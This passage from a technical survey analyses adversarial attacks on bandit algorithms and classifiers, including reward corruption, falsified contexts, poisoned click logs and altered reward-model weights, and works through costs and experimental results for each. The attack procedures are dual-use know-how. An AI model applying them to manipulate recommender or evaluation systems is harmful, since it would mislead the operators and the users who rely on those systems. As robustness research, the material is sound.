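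Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result about algorithms that use only each arm's average reward and number of pulls, and that favor arms with higher averages. For every such algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, there is a problem on which changing a vanishing share of rounds makes its regret grow in proportion to T.

Exp3 isn't in this class and withstands the attack. Its guarantee holds for any rewards that the attacker fixes before Exp3 draws an arm, so its regret on the rewards it receives stays low. If the attacker changes rewards by at most 1 in each of 100 rounds, regret on the true rewards can exceed regret on the received rewards by at most 200. UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy fail because a few early recorded rewards can determine what they do for the rest of the run, and choosing arms at random does not prevent this.

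Randomness can still make a single change less reliable. An attacker who falsifies contexts always acts before the algorithm pulls an arm, because the algorithm needs the context to choose one. In the experiments in *Learning to Attack*, a neural-network version of Thompson sampling had consistently lower regret under such attacks than the other algorithms. The attack succeeded against it 66% of the time, relying more on sustained influence over many rounds than on single changes.

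### Classifiers that choose at random

A classifier can also use randomness, for example by picking one of several trained networks for each input. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in its model of attack and defense, for every deterministic classifier there is a randomized one that outperforms it. On CIFAR-10, the paper's randomized classifier kept 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

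Here too, it matters whether the attacker must fix the input before the draw. If the attacker knew the draw, the classifier would be an ordinary deterministic network. Without knowing it, the attacker can still submit the same image repeatedly until a draw produces an error. If the classifier mislabels an image in 5% of draws, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that labels many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. A version that used the same alterations every time was more robust against persistent attackers.

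Randomness also complicates measurement. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a randomized classifier may label the same altered image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next, so a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer has a clear meaning. In the bandit attack model, the attacker does not need repeated attempts, because it sees every draw and can wait for the useful ones without penalty.

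### When the visitors do the exploring

Without contexts, the greedy algorithm can abandon the best arm after one bad reward. But Bogunovic and colleagues proved that it can be robust when contexts vary enough, even if the attacker sees every choice and the algorithm does not know the attacker's budget.

In this setting, d numbers describe each option for the current visitor. One of them might measure how well an article matches the visitor's interests. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same unknown weights for all options and visitors. The algorithm estimates the weights from all past rewards and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. A false reward for a sports article may make sports look less attractive in general, but the algorithm may still show a sports article to a keen sports fan. That visitor's genuine reward then helps to correct the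 estimate for everybody.

The proof requires random variation in the contexts. Even among the options that the greedy algorithm selects, the contexts must vary in every direction by at least some amount λ₀. After t rounds, the algorithm then has information of about λ₀t in every direction, and a total budget C can shift its estimated weights by at most about C/(λ₀t). Adding this up over all rounds gives (C/λ₀) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or about (C/λ₀) log T. The full regret bound is of the order of

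(1/λ₀) × (√(dT log T) + C log T).

This does not contradict the C² result for unknown budgets, because the proof of that result uses a problem in which the options never vary. However, the factor 1/λ₀ is at least d, since the contexts have length at most 1 and λ₀ therefore cannot exceed 1/d. If all visitors are nearly alike, λ₀ is close to zero and the factor is so large that the bound is useless.

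Bogunovic and colleagues tested this with 25 options, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 50. Under an attack that reversed the sign of the rewards, the greedy algorithm's regret was still rising steadily at the end when they added no random variation to the contexts. With enough added variation, the regret curve was nearly flat.

They also ran a test on MovieLens with no artificial variation, offering 30 random films in each of 20,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 150, slightly more than √T. The greedy algorithm recovered, as did versions of UCB and Thompson sampling for linear rewards, which suggests that the films themselves were varied enough to allow recovery. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that a stronger attack might still have succeeded.

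## Which bandit algorithms can be steered, and how cheaply

A general theorem links an algorithm's regret to the budget needed to attack it. If the algorithm's regret without an attack is at most R, an attacker with a budget of order R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. Wang and colleagues adapted the theorem from Zuo's 2024 paper and from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022).

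### Two sites that look the same

The proof by He and colleagues uses two problems that the algorithm cannot tell apart. With two arms, we can picture them as two news sites with noiseless rewards. On site A, the first article gives a reward of 1/4 and the second gives 1/8. On site B, the first article also gives 1/4, but the second gives 3/8. The attacker works on site B and wants the algorithm to behave as if it were on site A, where the first article is best.

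1. On site A, each showing of the second article adds 1/8 to the regret. If regret is at most R on average, the algorithm shows that article at most 8R times on average. With probability at least 1/2, it therefore shows it at most 16R times.
2. On site B, the attacker subtracts 1/4 from the second article's reward each time the algorithm shows it, and stops after 16R showings. The total cost is at most 4R.
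3. Until the attacker stops, the algorithm receives exactly the rewards it would get on site A, so it makes the same choices. With probability at least 1/2, the attacker's budget lasts for the whole run.
4. In that case, the algorithm shows the better article at most 16R times and loses 1/8 in every other round. Its regret is at least (T − 16R)/8.

With R = 100 and 100,000 visitors, a budget of 400 is enough to cause a regret of at least 12,300 with probability 1/2.

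The attacker needs a smaller budget when there are more arms. If site A has ten articles and nine of them earn 1/8, those nine share the 8R showings, so at least one gets no more than 8R/9 showings on average. The attacker needs to hide only that article, which takes a budget of about 44 instead of 400. An algorithm with the usual regret of order √(KT) can therefore fail at a budget of order √(T/K). For a million visitors and 100 articles, that is about 100, ignoring constant factors.

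The theorem requires R to bound the regret on every site, including the one the attacker imitates. An algorithm that always shows the first article has no regret on site A and cannot be steered, but on site B it loses 1/8 per visitor even without an attack. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees each pull before changing the reward, so it does not cover the corruption model.

Two other conditions must hold. The changed reward must still be valid, as 1/8 is here, and the arms must be independent, so that the algorithm learns nothing about the second article from showing the first.

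### What an unknown budget rules out

If an algorithm does not know the attacker's budget C and has ordinary regret of order √T, its added regret cannot grow more slowly than C². More generally, if such an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β, then β must be at least 1/α. This is because, by the theorem, a budget of order T^α can push regret up to order T, so T^(αβ) must be at least of order T.

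| Regret without attack | Its size for a million rounds | Lowest added regret the theorem allows | Its size for a budget of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) | 1,000 | C² | 250,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | C^(3/2) | 11,200 |
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | C^(4/3) | 4,000 |

An operator who expects no attack would choose the first row. If the attacker has a budget of 500, the second row has the lowest total. For algorithms with logarithmic regret, no power of C is enough, because no power of log T grows as fast as T. By the same reasoning, a guarantee of the form T^α × C^β requires β to be at least 1/α − 1. Wang and colleagues found algorithms that match the limits for α = 1/2 in both the additive and multiplicative forms, but left open whether the other additive guarantees are achievable.

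An algorithm that knows the budget can do better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such an algorithm has higher regret even when nobody attacks. For a budget C, the version that Wang and colleagues analyse adds C/N to the uncertainty of an average over N rewards, and it drops an arm only when that arm's average trails the best by more than twice the total uncertainty. On the original news site, where the gap is 0.1, an algorithm with a known budget of 21 must show the second article more than 420 times before dropping it. Its regret is then at least 42, about four times UCB's regret over 100,000 visitors without an attack.

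An algorithm by He and colleagues for linear rewards with d weights takes an assumed attack budget as a setting. If the attacker stays within that budget, its regret over T rounds is of order d√T plus d times the assumed budget, up to logarithmic factors. With ten weights and a million rounds, an assumed budget of 1,000 leaves the bound at the usual order of 10,000, while an assumed budget of 10,000 raises it to about 100,000, even if there is no attack. They also prove that no algorithm with the same regret could tolerate a budget of a higher order.

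### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

An attacker can also steer Exp3 and similar algorithms, which keep their regret low even when an opponent sets the true rewards. Ma and Zhou designed an attack that works against any such algorithm with regret of order T^α, and the attacker needs to know only α. They use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so lower is better.

Suppose first that the target arm's loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. The attacker leaves the target arm's losses unchanged and reports a loss of 1 whenever the algorithm pulls another arm. Each non-target pull then adds at least ρ to the regret measured on the reported losses, so an algorithm with regret of order T^α can make only about T^α/ρ such pulls. The attacker changes the loss by at most 1 on each of them. For Exp3, both the number of non-target pulls and the total change to the losses are of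 order √T.

If the target's own loss is always 1, the attacker cannot make any other arm look worse, so it must also lower the target's reported loss in almost every round. The total change can still grow more slowly than T if these reductions shrink over time. Against Exp3, the best choice is to cap the target's loss in round t at 1 − t^(−1/4), which makes the reductions over T rounds add up to about (4/3) × T^(3/4). The gap between the arms is at least T^(−1/4) throughout, so regret of order √T allows at most about √T / T^(−1/4) = T^(3/4) non-target pulls. Shrinking the reductions faster would allow more non-target pulls, while shrinking them more slowly would increase the total change to the target's loss. For an algorithm with regret of order T^α, balancing the two gives a total change of order T^((1+α)/2).

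In a simulation of this harder case, the target always had a loss of 1 and the other arm a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 pulled the target 0.8% of the time without an attack and 92.4% of the time under attack. The attack changed the observed losses by a total of 114,000. Under the formula, about 76,000 of this came from changing the loss by 1 on each non-target pull, and most of the rest came from reducing the target's loss.

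Ma and Zhou also tested the easier case, in which the target arm had a loss of 0.5 and the other arm had a loss of 0. They attacked both Exp3 and ExpRb, a variant whose operator sets the attack budget it should withstand.

| Algorithm, over a million rounds | Pulls of the target arm | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget T^0.5 (1,000) | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| ExpRb, assumed budget T^0.7 (16,000) | 89.7% | 103,000 |
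| ExpRb, assumed budget T^0.9 (251,000) | 63.2% | 368,000 |

The attack always needed a larger total change than the budget ExpRb assumed, so these results do not break its guarantee. They show that the change needed rises quickly as the algorithm becomes more cautious. Exp3 also takes a far larger change to steer than UCB, because it learns more slowly and keeps returning to the arm that looks worse. A total change of about 1 can redirect UCB for a whole run.

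In the easier case, a total change to the losses of order T^α is the smallest that works against every algorithm with that regret. When the target's loss is always 1, it is not known whether a total change smaller than T^((1+α)/2) would be enough.

### When arms share their weights

On the news site, the attacker can lower the algorithm's estimate for the first article without changing its estimate for the second. In a linear bandit, all arms share the same unknown weights, so a false reward for one arm changes the predictions for others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, showed that these shared weights can make some targets impossible to promote with only a small total change to the rewards.

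Their example has three arms, each described by two numbers.

| Arm | Description | True reward with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second arm | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Third arm | (−1, 2) | 1 |

If the attack succeeds, the algorithm pulls the target in nearly every round. The attacker's budget is too small to change all those rewards, so the algorithm learns that the target really earns 1, which means that the second weight is 1. But the descriptions of the other two arms add up to (0, 4), so their predicted rewards add up to 4 whatever the first weight is. At least one of these arms therefore has a predicted reward of 2 or more and always looks better than the target.

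The attacker can't make the target look best just by reporting low rewards for both rivals. A low reward for the second arm lowers the first weight, which makes the third arm look better. A low reward for the third arm raises the first weight, which makes the second arm look better. The target can be the best arm only if the second weight is negative, and then the target's own reward would be below zero. The attacker would have to subtract more than 1 from nearly every reward the target gives, so the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T.

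Without the third arm, the attack is easy. The attacker can report rewards that fit the weights (−2, 1), which leave the target arm's reward at 1 and give the second arm a reward of 0.

The general condition follows the same logic. Let θ* be the true weights, x the description of the target and xₐ that of any other arm. An attacker can promote the target at a cost of o(T) exactly when there are false weights θ, of length at most 1, such that

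x · θ = x · θ* and xₐ · θ < x · θ* for every other arm a.

The false weights must give the target arm its true mean reward and every other arm a lower one. (The limit on length keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. Dividing all the numbers in the example by 10 satisfies it without changing the conclusion.) If such weights exist, the attacker can imitate a problem in which they are the true weights, and this steers any algorithm with o(T) regret to the target. If none exist, even LinUCB, the standard version of UCB for linear rewards, withstands every attack with a cost of o(T).

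Arms are independent when their descriptions give each arm its own weight. The attacker can then lower each rival's reward separately, so every target is attackable as long as the limit on the weights leaves room below the target's reward. The proof by He and colleagues uses independent arms, so its conclusion does not carry over to the three-arm example.

However, the protection covers only one target, so the site can still lose earnings. In the example, under false weights of (−0.2, 0.4), the third arm appears to earn 1, which is its true reward, while the original target appears to earn 0.4 and the second arm 0.6. An attacker willing to promote the third arm instead can therefore succeed. The third arm and the original target both truly earn 1, so the algorithm loses 2 in nearly every round, as it would have if the original attack had worked.

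An attacker who doesn't know the true weights must find out whether its target is attackable. Wang, Xu and Wang propose a two-stage attack. First, the attacker rewrites all rewards to fit an invented problem in which the target is best. The algorithm then pulls the target often, which lets the attacker estimate its true reward and check the condition. If suitable weights exist, the attacker bases its false rewards on them in the second stage and stops changing the target's rewards. Against LinUCB, it also raises or lowers one target reward at the switch to cancel the target's false rewards from the first stage.

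This attack requires a larger total change to the rewards than an attack on independent arms. Against LinUCB, the total is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, with a first stage of √T rounds. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate false rewards, it is of order T^(4/5). In simulations with 30 arms, ten weights and 10,000 rounds, most of the change came in the first stage, when the attacker has to alter almost every reward. Wang, Xu and Wang drew random problems until they found attackable ones, so their simulations don't measure how often a real catalogue would make the attack impossible.

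### Choosing several arms at once

A combinatorial bandit algorithm picks a set of basic arms in each round, such as the roads that make up a delivery route, and usually receives the outcome of each one. An attacker who wants it to keep choosing a particular set can distort the outcomes of basic arms outside that set, but even a large distortion may not be enough.

Suppose every road takes between 0 and 1 hour. The target route has three roads that take 0.8 hours each, or 2.4 hours in total. A rival route has two roads. Even if the attacker reports the longest possible time for both, the rival route appears to take 2 hours and still looks faster. The attacker would have to falsify the times on the target route itself on nearly every trip.

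*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) turns this into a condition for an attacker who can raise or lower the outcome of any basic arm the algorithm uses. The target set must remain the best after the attacker has made every basic arm outside it look as bad as possible. The paper also found that an attack's success may depend on whether the attacker knows the true means in advance. With independent arms, an attacker who starts without that knowledge can still succeed, but must change the rewards somewhat more.

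### Targets at the bottom of the scale

When rewards are bounded, the gap between the target arm's mean reward and the lowest possible reward matters even if the arms are independent. Ma and Zhou's attacker had to lower the losses of a target whose true loss was always 1, the maximum. For the same reason, an attacker who plants fake ratings before a site goes live has to raise the ratings of a target whose true mean is close to the lowest rating. Zeng and colleagues proved that no attack of this kind can succeed with much less manipulation than theirs.

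The proof concerns the last round of a run in which UCB has chosen the target every time. No rival's average can be below the lowest possible rating, so that rating plus any rival's bonus must be no larger than the target's average plus its own bonus. The attacker can meet this condition only by adding enough fake ratings for the rivals, the target or both.

With K arms and a difference of R between the highest and lowest ratings, the cheapest combination for a target near the bottom costs

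3 × (9σ² (K − 1) T² log T / 4R²)^(1/3)

fake ratings. Any attack that comes close to this minimum has to use the split described earlier, with about two-thirds of the fake ratings for the target.

The attacker needs many more fake ratings when the target's mean is close to the bottom of the scale. With ten films, a million rounds, like-or-dislike ratings and σ = 0.5, an attacker who knows the target's mean needs about 1,100 fake ratings if the mean is 0.5 and about 7,000 if it is 0.2. Below about 0.08, promoting the target becomes worthwhile, and the total rises towards the 124,000 needed for *Glitter*. These figures assume that UCB treats planted ratings exactly like real ones.

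### Arms that can only praise themselves

In some markets, the arms represent sellers with an interest in the outcome. Zeng and colleagues mention Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. A seller who can only inflate its own ratings is a much weaker attacker than one who can also lower competitors' ratings.

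In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, Feng, Parkes and Xu (2020) studied sellers who each control one arm and want it pulled as often as possible. A seller can raise the arm's reward whenever the algorithm pulls it, within a fixed total budget. However the sellers spend their budgets, UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all keep regret to the order of K log T or the sellers' combined budget, whichever is larger, where K is the number of arms and T the number of rounds.

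A calculation for the news site shows why. Suppose the publisher of the second article can add a total of 21 to its rewards over 100,000 visitors. After N showings, this raises the article's average by at most 21/N. UCB keeps choosing it only while the increase and the bonus together make up the gap of 0.1:

21/N + 3 × 0.1 × √(log 100,000 / N) = 0.1.

This gives about 418 showings, compared with 104 without manipulation, and raises regret from about 10 to 42. An attacker who instead lowered the first article's rewards by the same total of 21 would cause a regret of about 9,990.

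Feng and colleagues' guarantee offers no protection if the publisher can also post bad ratings for the first article, which restores the ordinary attack.

### Accuracy and robustness in classifiers

Classifier researchers also disagree about whether good performance and robustness conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used an artificial problem with two kinds of feature to argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two can conflict.

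In a version with 900 weak features, each weak feature has a mean of 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them alone is almost useless, but the average of all 900 identifies the class with 99.9% accuracy. The version also has one strong feature, which is either 1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time.

An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. This is too little to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy. But the attacker can give the weak features of a class A input exactly the distribution of class B by lowering each one by 0.2. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on their average then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

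No classifier, however sophisticated, can avoid the conflict. Suppose a classifier has 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the strong feature points to the wrong class in 5% of them. The classifier can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, because those mistakes alone would account for its entire 1% error rate. It must therefore follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. The attack makes the weak features disagree with the strong feature in the other 95% of inputs, so those inputs now look exactly like these cases. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, but they now point to the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

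Like the proof with the two news sites, this one has the attacker make one situation look exactly like another that calls for the opposite answer. But it only works if the classes are close enough together for the attacker to turn one into the other.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart real images from different classes are. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair differs by about 0.21 in at least one coordinate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit for attacks on that data set is 8/255, or about 0.03. If inputs from different classes are always more than twice the limit apart, a permitted change never brings an image closer to another class than to its own. A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible unaltered image is then both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

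Such a classifier exists, but training may not find it. Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods that produce functions that change abruptly near the data or generalise poorly to new images. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), Li, Jin and colleagues proved that for some well-separated classes, a network needs a size exponential in the number of input coordinates to be robust on new inputs, even though a much smaller network can be accurate on unaltered ones.

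Accuracy has nevertheless improved on both unaltered and attacked images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network correctly labeled 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 46% of attacked ones. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported about 94% and 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using larger networks and synthetic training images. They also found that people label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks change what the image appears to show. Some of the remaining errors under attack may therefore come from how the test defines a correct answer.

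These gains are evidence against a general law that more accuracy means less robustness. The artificial problem still proves that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. Whether it arises for other data depends on how far apart the classes are relative to how much an attacker can change each input.

If the arms are independent and rewards can be lowered far enough below the target arm's, an attacker can imitate a problem in which the target arm is best. The attacker then has to falsify only the rewards the algorithm collects from the other arms. Low regret limits how often the algorithm pulls those arms, so learning quickly also makes it easier to attack. Slower learning would force the attacker to falsify more rewards, at a rate the theorem specifies, whereas making a classifier less accurate isn't guaranteed to make it more robust.

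Attacks on bandits are more like attacks on classifiers when the arms share weights. In Wang, Xu and Wang's three-arm example, no set of false rewards within the attacker's budget can imitate a problem in which the original target is the best arm, much as no small change to an input can move it from one well-separated class to another. LinUCB withstands that attack and still learns at its normal speed.

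## Changed contexts and changed reward models

An attacker can alter the context that a bandit algorithm uses, much as they can alter a classifier's input. Some bandit algorithms get their rewards from a trained model instead of people, and an attacker can alter that model too. In both cases the attacker can change many numbers at once, as with an image, but the bandit algorithm also stores what it receives and learns from it.

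### Attacking rewards or contexts for every visitor

Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, studied a setting in which a list of numbers x describes each visitor. Each arm a has its own unknown weights θₐ, and its expected reward is the weighted sum θₐ · x, which lies between 0 and 1. LinUCB estimates each arm's weights from that arm's records and pulls the arm with the highest total

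estimated θₐ · x + βₐ √(x · Vₐ⁻¹ x).

The second term is the uncertainty bonus. The matrix Vₐ adds up the contexts recorded for the arm, so the bonus is large for visitors unlike those who have already seen that arm.

Their reward attack replaces every non-target reward with random noise that averages zero. The target has a positive expected reward for every visitor, so it becomes the best arm for all of them. Because the false rewards keep the same distribution throughout, an ordinary regret guarantee covers them, unlike the rewards in Liu and Shroff's attack, where the amounts subtracted shrink over time. On MovieLens and Jester, a collection of joke ratings, the target received on average more than 94% of a million pulls.

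The context attack leaves the rewards alone:

1. The attacker sees the context x and works out which arm LinUCB would pull.
2. If that arm is not a target, the attacker multiplies x by a number α greater than 1.
3. LinUCB pulls the same arm as before, because the change multiplies every arm's total by α.
4. The visitor gives a reward based on the true x, and LinUCB records it next to αx.

The arm now appears to earn the same reward from a context α times as large, so LinUCB's estimate of its weights tends towards θₐ/α. The attacker must know a lower bound ν on the target's expected reward. With α = 2/ν, the other arms appear to earn at most ν/2, so the target looks best for everyone.

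Suppose the news site describes each visitor by one number, which is 1 for a typical visitor, and the two articles' weights are 0.6 and 0.5. With ν = 0.5, the attacker multiplies the context by 4. LinUCB then records the first article's reward of 0.6 with a context of 4, which suggests a weight of 0.15. For the next typical visitor, it predicts a reward of 0.15 for the first article and 0.5 for the second. The false context also shrinks the first article's bonus, because V sums the squared contexts, so one record at 4 counts as much as 16 records at 1.

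The false input does damage only through the records and does not affect the current decision, which is almost the reverse of an adversarial example.

The abstract gives the attack cost as order log T, but the bound that Garcelon and colleagues prove for the context attack grows as (log T)³. The bound also requires true contexts to be no longer than ν/2 times the largest length the algorithm accepts, which is a quarter of that length on the example site. Longer contexts would exceed the limit once enlarged, and a simple check would catch them.

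The proof covers only LinUCB, because the attacker has to predict each pull. In the experiments, 30% of the arms were targets, and each run lasted a million rounds.

| Share of pulls going to target arms, before and after the attack | Synthetic data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
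| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

The attack barely affected Thompson sampling on the synthetic data. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's randomness explains this. A randomized algorithm sometimes pulls a target arm when the attacker expected another one, and the enlarged context then lowers the estimate for the target.

### Attacking one visitor

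An attacker may control only one visitor's context, for example through malware that alters the cookies on that person's computer. If x† is the visitor's true context, the attacker looks for the shortest change y that solves

minimize ‖y‖ subject to: the target's total at x† + y is at least ξ higher than every other arm's,

where ξ is a small margin. Szegedy and colleagues posed essentially the same problem for images.

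Sometimes no change to the context, however large, can make LinUCB choose the target. Suppose two articles have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target has weights (0.5, 0.5), and LinUCB has accurate estimates of them all. The target's score is then always midway between the other two, so no context can put it ahead of both. In general, LinUCB keeps a set of plausible weights for each arm. The attack is possible only if some plausible weights for the target lie outside the convex hull of the other arms' sets, so that they are not a weighted average of weights from those sets.

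Few arms had this protection in the real data. The share of weight vectors inside the convex hull of the others was 5% for Jester and 8% for MovieLens, compared with 20% for the synthetic data. When the target was the worst arm for the chosen visitor, the attack on LinUCB succeeded 88.3% of the time on synthetic data and almost always on Jester and MovieLens. A simplified attack on Thompson sampling succeeded 80.5% of the time on Jester but only 5.6% on MovieLens.

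As with other evasion attacks, the total change grows in proportion to T. The algorithm records the false contexts, but this probably works against the attacker. The target is a bad choice for this visitor, so its low rewards lower the algorithm's estimate of the target for contexts like the false one.

### Two kinds of harm from a false context

False contexts can cause an immediate mistake, a lasting error in the records, or both. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021) derives regret bounds that separate these two effects. In its setting, all arms share the weights θ, and each arm has its own context.

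If the attacker changes the pulled arm's context from x to x + c, the algorithm records x + c with a reward based on x. That reward is too low by c · θ for the recorded context, so a false context affects the estimates just as a false reward does. In the news example, changing the context from 1 to 4 has the same effect as subtracting 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from the reward.

The immediate mistake is limited by the size of the change in that round. For a version of LinUCB that allows for an attack budget of C, the regret bound under a context attack is therefore the bound for a reward attack plus C. Both bounds include a term of order d × C√T that comes from the records, where d is the number of values in each context and T is the number of rounds. With d = 10 and a million rounds, each unit of budget adds about 10,000 to the bound through the records and 1 through immediate mistakes, ignoring logarithms.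 These are upper limits on the damage, but they suggest that the records matter far more over a long run.

### Neural contextual bandits

Neural contextual bandits predict rewards with a neural network, so attackers can use the gradient methods developed for image classifiers. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, also known as *Learning to Attack* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026), presents an attack that does this without access to the victim's network. The attacker trains a substitute network to reproduce the victim's observed choices, then follows the substitute's gradients in repeated steps to find a change to the context of at most ε per coordinate. Attackers of black-box classifiers use substitutes too, but a bandit keeps learning, so its attacker has to retrain the substitute regularly on recent choices.

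The attacker also uses its own bandit algorithm to choose how much weight to give to fooling the victim, keeping the contexts statistically normal, and avoiding sudden jumps between rounds.

On Yelp data, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time against a neural version of UCB. Two algorithms designed to resist attacks reduced this to 58.2% and 53.4%. In runs of 5,000 rounds with 200 attacked rounds, the more resistant of the two had an average regret of 673 across three data sets. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper's theory assumes, at most 200 of this came from the attacked rounds and the rest came from other rounds, though some of it would have occurred without an attack.

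Telikani and Gandomi also state a theorem that the harm grows in proportion to the number of attacked rounds, counting only rounds in which the gap between the best arm and the target is too large for the permitted change to close. An algorithm with accurate predictions would not make a mistake in those rounds, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Poisoning the click log overnight

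Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, studied an earlier version of Liu and Shroff's overnight attack, for a site that uses context. The attacker wants the next day's rule to show a chosen article to visitors with context x*. Let Δ be the list of changes to the logged rewards. The attacker solves

minimize ‖Δ‖² subject to: the target's total at x* ≥ every other arm's total at x* + ε.

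The estimated weights are a linear function of the recorded rewards, and the bonuses depend only on the contexts, so every condition is linear in Δ. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly.

The solution changes rewards according to how much they influence predictions for x*. For visitors similar to x*, it raises the target's rewards and lowers those of its strongest rivals. The attack can fail only if no visitor in the records for the target and some rival has anything in common with x*, because changing the rewards then affects neither prediction. The attack therefore works on more visitors as the amount of data grows.

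All 100 simulated attacks, each with five arms and 1,000 records, succeeded, and the median length of Δ was 26% of the length of the original reward vector. Ma and colleagues then used real click data from Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles and 8,000 visits. The attacker had to flip 82 records to promote the worst article to the most common type of visitor, 9 for a moderately common type, and 19 for the rarest.

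The flips are at most 1.0% of the records, but clicks were rare. The reported ratios imply only about 250 genuine clicks, so 82 false ones, all on one article, would be easy to notice. The attack also affected other visitors. In the cases with 82 and 19 flips, more than half of later visits got a different article, compared with 7.5% in the case with 9. In simulations, this effect shrank as the contexts got longer, because changing the prediction for one visitor then had less influence on the others.

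The attack works through one ordinary update, as poisoning a classifier does. After that update, the feedback loop would probably help the site. The most common type of visitor appeared 5,508 times in the test data, so showing these visitors the promoted article would produce thousands of genuine rewards, far more than the 82 false clicks.

### Changing the model that gives the rewards

Developers sometimes use bandit algorithms to find the best of several image generators without producing thousands of images from each. To pull an arm, the algorithm takes an image from one generator, and a reward model, usually a public neural network, scores it. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who alters the reward model's weights before the developer downloads it. The attacker knows the stored images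 and their order but cannot change them or interfere once the bandit algorithm starts.

In the simplest version, d numbers describe each image, and its score is their weighted sum, with weights w. The attacker changes the weights to w + δ. For UCB to pull generator i instead of j after round t, δ must satisfy

(w + δ) · (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) > √(2 log t) × (1/√Nⱼ − 1/√Nᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the average of the images seen so far from generator i and Nᵢ is their number. The left side is the difference in average score, and the right side is the difference between the bonuses. After 4 images from i and 9 from j, for example, UCB pulls i next as long as its average score is less than 0.38 behind.

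The attacker can choose the whole sequence of pulls in advance. It then knows which images UCB will have received by each round, so every S and N is a fixed number. To force the sequence, δ must satisfy (T − K)(K − 1) linear inequalities, and finding the shortest such δ is again a quadratic program.

Hosseini and colleagues state that a solution exists whenever d exceeds the number of inequalities, which d ≥ KT ensures. Their proof treats the inequalities as linearly independent, but in long runs with three or more arms they are not, because they all use averages of the same T images. The conclusion still follows from a simpler argument. With at least as many weights as images, the attacker can generally give each image any score, and can then delay a generator's next selection by giving its latest image a low enough score.

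The change to the weights can be small because images contain a lot of random variation. If each of the d numbers in an image varies by about 1, the random part of the image has length about √d. Changing the weights by a length s in the direction of this random part changes the image's score by about s√d. With 10,000 numbers, a change of length 0.01 therefore moves the score by about 1. The random parts of different images are almost at right angles, so the change hardly affects other scores. For a fixed number of rounds, the length needed shrinks as 1/√d. In the linear classifier example, too, many tiny changes added up to a large one.

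The paper's bound is of order √(T³ log T × log d / (Kd)). For 100 rounds and three generators, ignoring constant factors, it falls below 1, the length of w, only when d reaches about 26 million. The attack needs far fewer dimensions in practice, partly because the attacker usually only wants to keep UCB from choosing the best generator. The attacker then needs to add an inequality only when UCB would otherwise choose that generator, which happened about log T times in simulations.

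This small change relies on random variation in the logged images, which would average out over more images. In the paper's theoretical setting, the best generator has a true mean score of 1 and the others have 0. Reversing that order takes a change of length at least 0.71, whatever the dimension.

The tests on real models used five image generators, 30 prompts and two public evaluators. One evaluator, ImageReward, scores how well an image matches its prompt, and the other is an aesthetic predictor from LAION. The attacker changed only a small part of each evaluator's network. The attack's success rate was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of prompts. In one example, the attack made UCB settle on Openjourney instead of Stable Diffusion 3.

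In a separate test, random changes to the weights left the success rate at about 25%, the same as with no change. Targeted changes of length 0.2 to 0.3 also defeated two bandit algorithms designed for corrupted rewards. These algorithms are built to handle limited corruption, but an altered reward model can distort every score.

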